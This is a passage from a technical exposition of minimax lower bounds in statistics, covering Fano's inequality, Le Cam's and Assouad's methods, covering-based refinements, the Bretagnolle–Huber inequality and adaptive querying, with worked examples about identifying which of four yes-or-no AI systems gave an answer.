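Each observation is now a vector of d numbers, equal to an unknown mean θ plus independent normal noise with variance σ² in every coordinate. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and θ. The obvious estimator is the sample mean of the n observations. Its error in each coordinate has variance σ²/n, so its expected loss is exactly dσ²/n for every θ. Kandasamy and colleagues ask whether any estimator could do substantially better in the worst case. Their argument follows, with the candidates centred on the origin.

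From here to the end of the section on choosing the parameters, logarithms are natural, so information is in nats. The log-likelihood ratio at y between normal distributions with means θ and θ′ is (‖y − θ′‖² − ‖y − θ‖²)/(2σ²). The divergence is the average of this ratio when y comes from the distribution with mean θ. In that case ‖y − θ′‖² averages dσ² + ‖θ − θ′‖² and ‖y − θ‖² averages dσ², so the divergence is ‖θ − θ′‖²/(2σ²) for one sample and n times that for n samples.

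A natural first choice of candidates is the corners of a cube. Every coordinate of θ is either +a or −a, which gives 2^d sign patterns. This choice fails, in an instructive way. Neighbouring corners differ in one sign and are 2a apart, so δ is only a. Opposite corners differ in every sign, and the divergence between them over n samples is 2na²d/σ². To keep that at a quarter of ln M = d ln 2, a² has to be σ² ln 2/(8n). In four or more dimensions the identification error is then at least 1/2, and the bound on the loss is

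a²/2 = (ln 2/16) σ²/n ≈ 0.043 σ²/n.

The factor d disappears because the closest pair determines the separation, while the farthest pair determines the upper bound on information, and these distances are very different in a cube.

The remedy is to discard most of the corners and keep a set in which no two are close. The Varshamov–Gilbert lemma, from coding theory, guarantees that this set can still be large. For d ≥ 8, it can contain at least 2^(d/8) sign patterns, any two of which differ in at least d/8 places.

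A counting argument proves the lemma. We pick any pattern, strike out every pattern that differs from it in fewer than d/8 places, and repeat with any remaining pattern until none are left. By a standard count, each pick removes at most 2^(d·h(1/8)) patterns, where h is the binary entropy in bits and h(1/8) = 0.544. Since there are 2^d patterns in total, the process lasts for at least 2^(0.456d) picks, which is more than the lemma needs. The bound requires only that such a set exists, so nobody has to write the patterns down.

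With the remaining corners as candidates, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Two patterns that differ in H places give means whose squared distance is 4a²H. Since H is at least d/8, the squared distance is at least a²d/2. This is (2δ)², so δ² = a²d/8.
2. H is at most d, so n samples carry at most n × 4a²d/(2σ²) = 2na²d/σ² nats about V.
3. There are at least 2^(d/8) candidates, so ln M ≥ (d/8) ln 2.
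4. Choose a² = σ² ln 2/(64n). The information is then at most (d/32) ln 2, which is at most a quarter of ln M.
5. Fano's inequality gives P_e ≥ 1 − 1/4 − ln 2/ln M. If d ≥ 32, there are at least 16 candidates, the last term is at most 1/4, and P_e ≥ 1/2.
6. The minimax risk is at least δ²/2 = a²d/16, which is

(ln 2/1024) × dσ²/n.

The sample mean has loss dσ²/n, so no estimator can improve on its worst-case loss by more than a constant factor, however large d and n are. The constant is about 1/1,477, which is so small that the pruned cube only matches the full cube's bound in 64 dimensions and gives a stronger one only in higher dimensions.

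A more careful calculation recovers much of this. The same counting argument gives at least 2^(0.39d) patterns that differ from one another in at least 15% of their places. Each candidate can then be compared with a normal distribution centred at the origin instead of with the other candidates, because any reference distribution gives a valid upper bound on the information. All the corners are equally far from the origin, and the divergence drops to a quarter of the largest pairwise one. When the value of a is chosen again for this setup, the constant in high dimensions rises to about 1/50.

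The true constant in front of dσ²/n is 1. If θ itself has a normal prior with variance τ² in each coordinate, the lowest average loss is d/(1/τ² + n/σ²). As τ grows, this approaches dσ²/n, the average loss of the sample mean, so the sample mean is exactly minimax. Exact calculations like this depend on special features of the normal distribution and are not known for most problems, whereas the Fano argument needs only distances and divergences.

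### Le Cam's two points and Assouad's cube

Fano's method has two rivals, which Kim (2018), in *Minimax lower bounds I*, dates to Lucien Le Cam in 1973 and Patrice Assouad in 1983. The simplest form of Le Cam's method uses just two candidates, 2δ apart. When these are equally likely, the lowest possible error is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Pinsker's inequality bounds TV by √(D/2), with the divergence D in nats, and Tyagi and Mohan (2019) combine the two facts into

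P_e ≥ ½ (1 − √(D/2)).

For two normal means, D = n(2δ)²/(2σ²) = 2nδ²/σ², so the loss is at least ½δ²(1 − δ√n/σ). This bound is largest at δ = (2/3)σ/√n, where it equals (2/27)σ²/n, or about 0.074σ²/n. Using the exact error probability of the two-way test instead of Pinsker's inequality raises the bound to 0.166σ²/n.

Both figures are respectable in one dimension, where the sample mean has loss σ²/n. But neither contains d, and no cleverer choice of two points would put it there. Two points lie on a line, and after a rotation their means differ in only one coordinate. The other d − 1 coordinates are pure noise to someone who has to choose between those two points, so the test is one-dimensional. Moving the points farther apart makes a mistake more expensive, but it also makes mistakes much rarer. (The two-point bound does fill the gap left above for fewer than 32 dimensions. There d is at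 most 31, so a constant times σ²/n is also a constant times dσ²/n.)

The general form of Le Cam's lemma is stronger than this. It compares two sets of distributions and allows mixtures within each, as the blog post *paper a (long time period)* (2009) explains. Mixtures can be very hard to tell apart even when their members are not, which makes the general form particularly useful when the target is a single number computed from a complicated unknown.

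Assouad's method keeps all 2^d corners of the cube, but instead of identifying the corner, it tests each sign separately and adds up the losses from these d two-way tests. In the normal example, an estimate on the wrong side of zero in some coordinate adds at least a² to the loss. Two corners that differ only in that sign are 2a apart, exactly as in the two-point problem with δ = a. Each coordinate therefore contributes at least (2/27)σ²/n, so the total is at least (2/27)dσ²/n. Fano's method gives a weaker bound on the full cube because it counts any wrong corner as one wrong sign, although an estimator that misses the corner typically gets many signs wrong. Assouad's method counts every wrong sign, but it requires a loss that is a sum over coordinates and candidates that form a cube.

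Here are the bounds side by side for 1,000 dimensions, in units of σ²/n:

| Candidates and method | Lower bound on the worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| Two points, Le Cam | 0.074 |
| All corners of the cube, Fano | 0.043 |
| Pruned cube, Fano, simple constants | 0.68 |
| Pruned cube, Fano, better constants | about 20 |
| All corners of the cube, Assouad | 74 |
| Loss of the sample mean | 1,000 |

Yu (1997), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam*, brought the three methods together in a volume in honour of Le Cam. She connected Le Cam's method with Assouad's and Assouad's with Fano's, so the three are more closely related than their separate proofs suggest. She then tried all three on the problems of estimating a whole curve, a smooth density on the interval from 0 to 1, and a single number, the integral of the density's squared first derivative.

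### Choosing the parameters

Assouad's method does much better than Fano's on the normal mean. Fano's method works best when the candidates don't form a cube. Scarlett and Cevher use regression with a single non-zero coefficient as a running example, and the same idea applies to the mean. Suppose at most one of the d coordinates of θ is non-zero, and we don't know which. The candidates are the 2d vectors with +ε or −ε in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere.

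Every two of these are at least √2·ε apart, so δ² = ε²/2. Measured from a normal distribution centred at the origin, each has divergence nε²/(2σ²) over n samples. Setting this to half of ln(2d) gives ε² = σ² ln(2d)/n, and the bound becomes

(σ²/2n) ln(2d) × [1/2 − ln 2/ln(2d)].

In 1,000 dimensions the bound is about 1.55σ²/n. It grows with the logarithm of the dimension d because we don't know which coordinate matters. An estimator that replaces the small coordinates of the sample mean with zeros achieves a loss of the same order, σ² ln d/n, while the sample mean itself has a loss of 1,000σ²/n. The logarithm comes entirely from the number of candidates, so a two-point argument can't produce it.

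Density estimation works the same way when the loss is the largest error anywhere on the curve, the problem Has'minskiĭ studied in 1978. Each candidate is the flat density on the interval from 0 to 1 plus one small wiggle of width h, with equal area above and below the flat density. The wiggle can go in about 1/h places. If the density has smoothness β (for β = 2, roughly a bounded second derivative), the wiggle can be about h^β high, which is also the distance between any two candidates. Each candidate's divergence from the flat density is about the squared height times the width, or h^(2β+1) per sample.

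The information in n samples must stay below a fraction of ln(1/h), which allows h to be about (ln n/n)^(1/(2β+1)). The unavoidable error is therefore of order

(ln n/n)^(β/(2β+1)).

For β = 2 the exponent is 2/5, so halving the error takes nearly six times as much data if we ignore the logarithm. Halving the error of a sample mean takes four times as much.

In all these examples, the candidates must be numerous, hard to tell apart using the data, and far apart in the loss. These requirements conflict. In the 32-dimensional normal example, with the simple constants above, doubling a quadruples the loss from each mistake, but it also raises the upper bound on the information from a quarter of ln M to all of it, so the lower bound on the loss disappears. Halving a makes the candidates harder to identify and raises the lower bound on the error probability from 50% to 69%, but the loss from each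 mistake is a quarter as large, so the bound on the loss falls by about two thirds. Adding candidates raises ln M but puts them closer together, as in the full cube.

Scarlett and Cevher call the selection "somewhat of an art" and note that a proof often looks easy once somebody has found the right set. They describe three usual ways to find it. One can write the candidates down, as in the example with one non-zero coordinate, prove that a good set exists without exhibiting it, or pack as many points as possible into the whole space.

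### Failure to identify is not yet a loss

The requirement that candidates be far apart in the loss is easy to forget because it isn't part of Fano's inequality. If the loss depends only on whether a system leans towards "yes" or "no", confusing system 1 with system 2 adds no loss, however often it happens. An identification error implies an estimation error only because the packing keeps candidates at least 2δ apart.

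Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) made this mistake and then corrected it in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. They compare two ways for an AI agent to learn from experience: storing notes to look up later, and changing the weights of the underlying model. Their test case is a rule that assigns an output to every pair of concepts in some field. A model with fixed weights sees K worked examples of the rule and must predict the output for pairs it hasn't seen. Their main theorem assumes that the model's accuracy on unseen pairs stays below some ceiling less than 1, and in an appendix they try to derive such a ceiling from Fano's inequality.

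The first step is sound. Let V be the true rule, drawn from M equally likely ones. Each example reveals one output from a set of size |𝒴|, so K examples carry at most K log₂|𝒴| bits about V. The probability of naming the wrong rule is therefore at least

η = 1 − (K log₂|𝒴| + 1)/log₂ M.

Xu and colleagues had concluded that accuracy on unseen pairs must also fall short by a fixed margin. The corrected appendix withdraws this conclusion because two different rules may disagree on an arbitrarily small share of the pairs.

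The gap between identifying a rule and predicting its outputs can be wide. Suppose there are a million pairs, yes-or-no outputs and 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules, which agree everywhere except on the same 100 pairs. Twenty examples carry at most 20 bits, so η = 1 − 21/100, and any method picks the wrong rule at least 79% of the time. Yet a model that knows the common part and guesses at random on those 100 pairs is right on at least 99.99% of all pairs. Without further assumptions, Xu and colleagues can show only that the average error rate on the N − K unseen pairs is at least η/(N − K), which here means at least 0.79 expected mistakes in nearly a million answers.

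The repair is to assume a packing. Suppose that every two rules disagree on at least a share 2ρ of all N pairs (here ρ is a number, not a distance function). The K examples can remove at most K of those disagreements, so on the unseen pairs any two rules still differ on a share of at least

2ε = (2ρN − K)/(N − K).

If a model's predictions are wrong on less than a fraction ε of the unseen pairs, the rule closest to those predictions is the true one. By the reduction given earlier, the average error on unseen pairs is then at least εη. If the 2¹⁰⁰ rules in the example disagreed pairwise on at least 20% of the million pairs, ε would be almost exactly 0.1, and no model could average more than about 92% accuracy after 20 examples.

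The appendix doesn't settle the empirical question of whether the rules in a real field are that far apart. The correction doesn't affect the main theorem, which assumes the accuracy ceiling. But where nobody has shown that the rules are that far apart, the ceiling no longer follows from Fano's inequality, so Xu and colleagues need to measure it.

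## Sharper forms and where the inequality is loose, 1994 to 2020

The earlier upper bounds on information grow in proportion to the number of observations. For the four AI systems, at 0.325 bits per answer, the bound exceeds the initial 2 bits of uncertainty at seven answers. Fano's inequality then gives no lower bound on the error probability, even though seven answers are far too few to identify the system.

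### Bounding the information with a covering

Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-theoretic determination of minimax rates of convergence*, used a limit that grows more slowly. Suppose N distributions Q₁, …, Q_N cover the candidates, which means that every candidate P_v has a KL divergence of at most ε from at least one of them. Then

I(V;Y) ≤ log₂ N + ε.

Scarlett and Cevher prove this by comparing every candidate with the average of the Q's, Q̄ = (Q₁ + … + Q_N)/N. Any reference distribution gives a valid upper bound on the information, so I(V;Y) is at most the largest D(P_v‖Q̄). Let Q_j be the member of the covering closest to P_v. Since Q̄(y) is at least Q_j(y)/N for every observation y,

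log₂ (P_v(y)/Q̄(y)) ≤ log₂ N + log₂ (P_v(y)/Q_j(y)).

Averaging over data from P_v gives D(P_v‖Q̄) ≤ log₂ N + D(P_v‖Q_j) ≤ log₂ N + ε.

The first term, log₂ N, is the most information the observer could gain from being told which Q_j is closest to the true source. The second, ε, is the most the data could then add. With n independent observations the limit becomes log₂ N + nε, so only the second term grows.

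Two distributions cover the four systems well, one giving "yes" 80% of the time and the other 20%. Every system is within 0.053 bits of one of them. Ten answers therefore carry at most 1 + 0.53 = 1.53 bits, and Fano's inequality gives an error floor of 7%. The old limit gave no floor, but the new one is still well below the 26% error rate of the best possible observer after ten answers.

The covering bound matters most in minimax proofs, because it reduces them to counting. Let M(r) be the largest number of members of a class with every two at least r apart, and let N(ε) be the smallest number of distributions that cover the class to within ε. Taking the largest packing as the list of candidates gives, for squared distance and with everything in nats,

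minimax risk ≥ (r/2)² [1 − (ln N(ε) + nε + ln 2)/ln M(r)].

In *Global Fano's method*, Han and Chen (2021) suggest choosing ε to minimize ln N(ε) + nε, then choosing r so that the bracket is about one half. This doesn't require designing a clever set of candidates.

Scarlett and Cevher do the calculation for densities on [0, 1] that are at least a positive number η everywhere and whose total rise and fall is at most a constant Γ. The distance ‖f − g‖ is the square root of the integral of (f − g)².

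1. To count a packing, cut the interval into m pieces and move the flat density up or down by a height h on each. The total rise and fall is of order mh, so h can be of order 1/m. Patterns that differ on a fixed share of the pieces are also about 1/m apart, and the Varshamov–Gilbert lemma supplies exponentially many of them. So ln M(r) is at least of order 1/r. Yang and Barron's work shows that it is no larger than that order either.
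2. The largest packing is also a covering. If some density were more than r away from every member, we could add it to the packing, which would then not have been the largest.
3. The KL divergence between f and g is at most the integral of (f − g)²/g, and hence at most ‖f − g‖²/η. A covering to within √(ηε) in distance is therefore a covering to within ε in KL divergence, so ln N(ε) is at most of order 1/√ε.
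4. The sum of 1/√ε and nε is smallest, up to constants, when the two are equal. That happens at ε of order n^(−2/3), where the information is at most of order n^(1/3).
5. For the bracket to be one half, ln M(r) must be twice this, so r is of order n^(−1/3). The squared error is then at least of order n^(−2/3).

A known estimator achieves this rate, so the lower bound is tight up to a constant factor. Halving the error, rather than the squared error, takes eight times as much data.

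The same five steps work for other classes. If ln M(r) grows like r^(−a), and the KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, the balance in the fourth step gives an error of order n^(−1/(a+2)). Han and Chen derive the last three rows of this table one at a time:

| Unknown function | Growth of ln M(r) | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Density with bounded rise and fall | 1/r | n^(−1/3) |
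| Density in d dimensions with smoothness s | r^(−d/s) | n^(−s/(2s+d)) |
| Non-decreasing regression function | 1/r | n^(−1/3) |
| Convex regression function on a d-dimensional cube | r^(−d/2) | n^(−2/(4+d)) |

The method does less well when the unknown is a finite list of numbers. For a single normal mean between 0 and 1, ln M(r) is about ln(1/r), so halving r increases it by only 0.69 instead of doubling it. Even the best choice of r gives a lower bound of order 1/(n ln n) on the squared error, while the true order is 1/n. Scarlett and Cevher note that for vectors and matrices, a set of close candidates chosen by hand typically works better.

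### Guesses that need only be close

An observer doesn't always need the exact name. Duchi and Wainwright (2013), in *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation*, count a guess as wrong only if it is more than some distance t from the truth. Let P_t be the probability of that, and let N_t be the largest number of candidates within t of any one guess. If the M candidates are equally likely,

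P_t ≥ 1 − (I(V;Y) + 1)/log₂(M/N_t).

This is the simplified form of Fano's inequality with M replaced by M/N_t, roughly the number of regions the observer still has to tell apart.

The proof hardly changes. The yes-or-no variable E now records whether the guess is too far away. If the guess is close, V is one of at most N_t candidates, so some uncertainty remains even after a success:

H(V|V̂) ≤ h(P_t) + P_t log₂ M + (1 − P_t) log₂ N_t.

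Replacing h(P_t) by 1 and H(V|V̂) by the smaller quantity log₂ M − I(V;Y), then rearranging, gives the bound.

The new form repairs the earlier full-cube bound for a normal mean in d dimensions, which treated every wrong corner as having only one wrong sign. The new form counts a guess as wrong only if it misses more than 15% of the signs. At most about 2^(0.61d) of the 2^d corners are within that distance of any given corner, so log₂(M/N_t) is at least 0.39d. Every wrong guess means a squared error of at least 0.15da², where a is the size of each coordinate. In high dimensions the resulting bound is about dσ²/(50n), which matches the bound from the pruned cube with its better constants but requires no pruning.

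Duchi and Wainwright apply this to estimating a normal mean with at most s non-zero coordinates out of d. Their candidates are all the vectors with exactly s entries equal to +ε or −ε and the rest zero. Some of these are close together, which would weaken the ordinary argument, but the new one gives a lower bound on the squared error of the right order, σ²s ln(d/s)/n. For the regression version of the problem, Duchi and Wainwright need only a counting argument, whereas an earlier proof by Candès and Davenport used a concentration theorem for random matrices to show that a packing with special covariance properties exists.

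A shortlist is another case. Scarlett and Cevher allow the guess to come from a different set than the candidates, so it can be a list of k names, and it is close to the truth if the true name is on it. Every list is close to exactly k candidates. Let P now be the probability that the true name is missing. Then

P ≥ 1 − (I(V;Y) + 1)/log₂(M/k),

and the exact form is

H(V|Y) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(M − k) + (1 − P) log₂ k.

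After one answer, 1.675 bits of uncertainty remain about which of the four systems gave it. By the exact form of the inequality, a two-name shortlist then omits the right system at least 17.8% of the time. The best shortlist names systems 1 and 2 after a "yes" and systems 3 and 4 after a "no", and it fails 20% of the time. The simplified form gives a negative lower bound here.

With more candidates, the floor falls quickly as the list gets longer. The next table assumes 1,024 equally likely candidates and data that carry 5 bits. The last column applies to the earlier log file, which contains the source's name half the time and is otherwise blank.

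| Names on the list | Floor, simplified form | Floor, exact form | Lowest failure rate with the half-blank log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 8 | 14% | 19% | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 9% | 49% |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 48% |

The exact floor reaches zero at 32 names because a log with 5 bits of information could narrow 1,024 candidates down to 32 every time, and a list of those 32 would always include the right one. A longer shortlist hardly helps with the half-blank log, which either identifies the system or provides no information about it.

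If the unknown is continuous, volumes replace M and N_t. Suppose a system's frequency of "yes" is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and an observer wants to estimate it to within 0.1 from one answer. An interval of width 0.2 covers a fifth of the range, so the denominator is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. One answer carries 0.279 bits about the frequency, so the estimate must be off by more than 0.1 at least 45% of the time. The best rule guesses 0.9 after a "yes" and 0.1 after a "no", and it is off by more than 0.1 in 64% of cases.

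### A proof from a single event

The original proof splits up entropies. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive a whole family of such bounds from one yes-or-no event. They start from the data-processing inequality for divergences: applying the same processing to data from P and data from Q can't increase the divergence between them. The processing can be as drastic as recording only whether some event A happened. Write

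D₂(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

for the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. Then D₂(P(A)‖Q(A)) ≤ D(P‖Q).

To get Fano's inequality, compare the real experiment with a decoupled one. In the decoupled experiment someone picks V as before but draws Y from the mixture P̄, so that Y has nothing to do with V. The divergence between the pair (V,Y) in the real experiment and in the decoupled one is exactly I(V;Y). Let A be the event that the guess is right. Its probability is 1 − P_e in the real experiment. In the decoupled one it is 1/M, because there the guess is no better than chance. So

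D₂(1 − P_e‖1/M) ≤ I(V;Y).

Written out, the left side is log₂ M − h(P_e) − P_e log₂(M − 1), and this is Fano's inequality.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues are careful about credit. Han and Verdú (1994), in *Generalizing the Fano inequality*, had already reduced the problem to a single event and then bounded D₂ from below. They also allowed infinitely many candidates with unequal chances. If q is the prior probability of the most likely candidate, no guess in the decoupled experiment is right more often than that, so q takes the place of 1/M. Gerchinovitz and colleagues obtain

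P_e ≥ 1 − (I(V;Y) + log₂(2 − q))/log₂(1/q),

and a theorem of Han and Verdú is a special case of their result.

This can make a large difference. Suppose 16 candidates share 99.9% of the prior probability equally and a million others share the remaining 0.1%. With no data, the best guess is wrong 93.8% of the time. Fano's inequality in its usual exact form gives a lower bound of only 17%, because the term P_e log₂(M − 1) allows for errors spread over more than a million candidates. The formula with q gives 76%, and using D₂ directly gives the true 93.8%.

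The term log₂(2 − q), which replaces the 1 in the textbook simplification, is useful even when the candidates are equally likely. For one answer from the four systems, q is 1/4 and the term is 0.81, which raises the simplified floor from 34% to 43%, as high as the exact one. For the earlier case of two equally likely candidates and 0.2 bits of information, the formula with q gives 21.5%, while the exact form gives 24.3%.

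### Overlapping events, probabilities and other divergences

The event proof requires only one event A_v for each candidate v, and these events may overlap, whereas the entropy proof requires a guess that is either right or wrong. For a shortlist of k candidates, A_v is the event that the list contains v. In the decoupled experiment, the list contains the true name with probability k/M, so replacing 1/M with k/M directly gives the exact shortlist bound.

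Gerchinovitz and colleagues also replace events with random variables between 0 and 1. For example, if an observer reports a probability for each candidate instead of naming one, the bound limits the average probability given to the true candidate. They apply this to Bayesian estimation of a normal mean, which produces a posterior distribution. For at least one value of the mean, the expected posterior probability within a distance of (σ/8)√(d/n) from the true mean is at most 55% in one dimension and 37% in two, and this limit falls towards 21% as the dimension d grows. The result holds for any prior, and for any other way of turning data into a probability distribution.

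They found no earlier work in which these variables didn't have to add up to 1 or the reference distribution could differ between candidates.

Another advantage is that the data-processing inequality holds for many measures of divergence besides KL. The chi-squared divergence is Σ P(y)²/Q(y) − 1, and the squared Hellinger distance is Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))². For one answer from the four systems, measured from a fair coin, the three measures give different floors:

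| Measure | Average over the four systems | Error floor |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.325 bits | 43% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.40 | 48% |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.127 | 40% |

The true minimum is 55%, so the chi-squared divergence gives the closest floor here. It loses this advantage as observations accumulate, because KL divergence adds over independent observations while 1 plus the chi-squared divergence multiplies. For system 1 that factor is 1.64 per answer, or about 141 after ten answers, and the chi-squared floor is then zero.

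Statisticians used Pinsker's inequality for two candidates and Fano's for more. In *A new lower bound for multiple hypothesis testing*, Birgé (2005) sought one result for any number of candidates, M. Let K be the average divergence, in nats, of the other candidates from the first. He proved that for at least one candidate, the probability of correct identification is at most the larger of K/ln M and a constant, which is 0.759 for two candidates and falls towards 0.640 as M grows. So if the candidates are close enough together, at least one is misidentified at least 24% of the time, whatever M is.

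Gerchinovitz and colleagues describe the lemma as "extremely popular among (French) statisticians". They point out that it fixes one of the candidates as the reference, when another distribution might give a smaller divergence, and that it concerns the worst-identified candidate instead of the average. Their own alternative, in nats, is

P_e ≥ 1 − 1/M − √(I(V;Y)/max(ln M, 2)).

This bound reduces to Pinsker's inequality for two candidates and serves the same purpose as Fano's inequality for many. With two candidates and 0.2 bits of information, it gives a minimum error probability of 23.7%, close to the exact value of 24.3%.

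### Above capacity, errors become almost certain

In its original application, Fano's inequality gives only a weak converse. At a rate R above the capacity C, it shows that the error probability is at least about 1 − C/R, as derived earlier. None of these refinements turns this into a strong converse, which shows that the error probability tends to 1.

Fano's inequality can't give the stronger conclusion because it uses only the average amount of information. A channel could deliver the whole message with probability C/R and otherwise deliver nothing. It would convey nC bits on average, and its receiver would be right about C/R of the time. The inequality has to hold for this channel too, so it can't rule out that success rate. On a memoryless channel, however, the noise averages out over a long message, so the receiver gets close to nC bits almost every time, which is almost never enough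 to identify the message.

The decoupled experiment can show this if we keep track of the whole distribution of the likelihood ratio. Let P be the real experiment and Q the decoupled one. For any event A and any threshold t,

P(A) ≤ P(likelihood ratio above 2^t) + 2^t Q(A),

because wherever the ratio is at most 2^t, P is at most 2^t times Q.

The earlier channel flips 10% of binary symbols and uses 1,000 symbols to send one of 2⁷⁵⁰ messages. In the decoupled experiment, the received string is completely random, so the guess is right with probability 2⁻⁷⁵⁰. Each unflipped symbol adds 0.848 bits to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and each flipped one subtracts 2.322, for an average total of 531 bits. With t = 715, the total exceeds t only if the channel flips at most 41 symbols, when 100 is typical. The probability of that is below 3 in 100 billion. The other term is 2⁷¹⁵⁻⁷⁵⁰ = 2⁻³⁵,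 also about 3 in 100 billion. The receiver is therefore right less than once in 10 billion messages, while Fano's inequality shows only that it is wrong at least 29.1% of the time.

This also affects estimates of how much data is needed. Scarlett and Cevher write n* for the number of observations at which identification first becomes possible in a large problem. Fano's inequality typically shows that keeping the error probability below δ takes at least about (1 − δ)n* observations, while a strong converse raises this bound to about n* for every δ below 1. If an error probability of one half is acceptable, Fano's inequality therefore gives a bound of only about n*/2, even though nearly n* observations are necessary.

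### Very small errors

The inequality also gives a weak bound on how many more observations are needed to reduce a small error to a tiny one. To reach an error probability δ, the data must carry at least log₂ M − φ(δ) bits. As δ falls to zero, this requirement rises only to log₂ M, because V has no more entropy than that. With two equally likely candidates, an error of 5% requires 0.714 bits and an error of one in a million requires 0.99998 bits. If each observation carries at most a fixed number of bits, the lower bound on the number of observations is only 40% higher for the second target than for the first. The number actually needed grows without limit, like log(1/δ).

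Much of the looseness comes from treating information as additive, although later answers add less than earlier ones. Systems 1 and 4, for example, answer "yes" 90% and 10% of the time, and the best test needs 23 answers to tell them apart with an error below one in a million. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 19 answers when H(V|Y) is calculated exactly. The lower bound falls to 2 when the information in n answers is replaced by its usual upper bound, n times the information in one answer. People use that upper bound because H(V|Y) is hard to calculate in larger problems.

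One remedy is to change the reference in the event proof. In the decoupled experiment, a guess is right with probability 1/M, so D₂(1 − δ‖1/M) can't exceed log₂ M, however small δ is. Suppose we instead compare two candidates directly, and let A be the event that the observer names the first. If neither error probability exceeds δ, then A has probability at least 1 − δ under the first candidate and at most δ under the second. The divergence between them must then be at least D₂(1 − δ‖δ), which grows like log(1/δ).

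The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, published in 1978, turns this into a bound on the sum of the two error probabilities. Let α be the probability of error when the first candidate is the true one, and β when the second is. Let D be the KL divergence of the first from the second, in nats. The version with the improved constant of Gerchinovitz and colleagues is

α + β ≥ e^(−1/e) e^(−D) ≈ 0.69 e^(−D).

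The original constant was 1/2. For the proof, apply data processing to the event that the observer names the first candidate:

D ≥ (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β) + α ln(α/(1 − β)).

The last term is at least α ln α, since 1 − β is at most 1, and α ln α is never below −1/e. Therefore

−D ≤ (1 − α) ln(β/(1 − α)) + 1/e.

Now take exponentials. The exponential function is convex, so e^((1 − α)x) is at most (1 − α)e^x + α for any x. With x = ln(β/(1 − α)) this gives

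e^(−D) ≤ e^(1/e) (β + α),

which is the inequality.

If the two candidates are equally likely, the error probability is (α + β)/2, so P_e ≥ 0.346 e^(−D). Pinsker's inequality gives nothing once D reaches 2 nats, but this bound never reaches zero. For n independent observations with divergence D₁ each, it means that an error of δ requires

n ≥ ln(0.346/δ)/D₁.

Systems 1 and 2, which answer "yes" 90% and 70% of the time, have D₁ = 0.116 nats. One answer carries 0.047 bits about which of the two gave it. The number of answers needed to tell them apart is then:

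| Method | Error of 5% | Error of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsker's inequality | at least 14 | at least 18 |
| Fano's inequality, with n times the information in one answer | at least 16 | at least 22 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber inequality | at least 17 | at least 110 |
| Best possible test | 40 | about 330 |

When δ is 5%, the three bounds nearly agree. When δ is one in a million, Fano's inequality is too low by a factor of 15 and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality by a factor of 3. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality has the right dependence on δ, but it remains too low by a factor of 3 as δ falls further, because the best test's error shrinks at a rate of 0.034 nats per answer (the Chernoff information) and the bound uses 0.116 instead.

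Unlike Fano's inequality, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality doesn't involve the number of candidates, so problems with many candidates call for both. An observer who must identify every one of M candidates with an error probability of at most δ must be able to tell the closest two apart. Suppose there are 1,024 candidates, each answer carries at most 0.3 bits, and the closest two candidates are as similar as systems 1 and 2. For an error probability of 5%, Fano's inequality requires at least 31 answers and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality at least 17. For one in a million, Fano's inequality requires at least 34 and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality at least 110.

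## Observers that choose their questions, 2019 to 2026

The bounds so far treat the data as fixed in advance, so the observer only decides what to conclude from them. But a doctor can choose the next test after reading the last result, and a monitor can choose its next prompt after reading the last reply. Let X_i be the i-th question and Y_i its answer. A non-adaptive observer chooses all n questions beforehand, while an adaptive observer chooses X_i after seeing the earlier questions and answers.

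With fixed data, I(V;Y) depends only on the sources, so one calculation covers every estimator. Adaptive observers get different data from the same sources, so a bound has to hold for every way of choosing the questions. The usual shortcut of adding up the information in separate answers also fails. It assumes that the answers are independent given V, which is generally false if the first answer determines the second question.

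Adding up the information that each answer carries separately can miss everything the observer learns. Suppose all four systems answer the first question by tossing a coin, but answer truthfully when asked which group they belong to. After a "yes" the observer asks "Are you system 1 or 2?", and after a "no" the observer asks "Are you system 3 or 4?". The first answer carries no information about V. Neither does the second on its own, since a "yes" means nothing to someone who doesn't know the question. The sum is therefore zero, but the observer, who has both answers, has learned a full bit. Measuring each answer's information given its question corrects this.

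### The adaptive bound

Scarlett and Cevher give the bound in this form:

I(V;X,Y) ≤ Σ I(V;Y_i|X_i),

where X and Y stand for all n questions and answers. It needs two assumptions. The observer chooses each question from the history alone, possibly with coin tosses, and the source's answer depends only on V and the current question.

For the proof, let W_i be the history before question i. The chain rule gives

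I(V;X,Y) = Σ [I(V;X_i|W_i) + I(V;Y_i|W_i,X_i)].

The first term is zero. As Zhang, Zhu and Xie explain in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026), once the history is fixed, only the observer's own randomness affects the choice, and that has nothing to do with V. The second term is

H(Y_i|W_i,X_i) − H(Y_i|V,W_i,X_i) ≤ H(Y_i|X_i) − H(Y_i|V,X_i) = I(V;Y_i|X_i).

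Dropping the history can only raise the first entropy, and it leaves the second unchanged because the source ignores the history.

If no answer can carry more than C bits, n answers carry at most nC, and the simplified form of Fano's inequality becomes

P_e ≥ 1 − (nC + 1)/log₂ M.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely candidates with an error of at most 5% therefore takes at least nine yes-or-no questions, however cleverly the observer chooses them.

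If the source stores the conversation, its answer depends on the earlier exchange as well as the latest question. The bound still holds if X_i includes the whole exchange so far, but C then has to cover every possible exchange.

### What adaptivity can gain

C must also cover every probability distribution over V that the observer might reach. Scarlett and Cevher warn that V need not stay uniform once X_i is known, because X_i depends on earlier answers, which depend on V.

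Ignoring this can produce a false floor. Suppose the observer may ask the four systems three questions:

| Question | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
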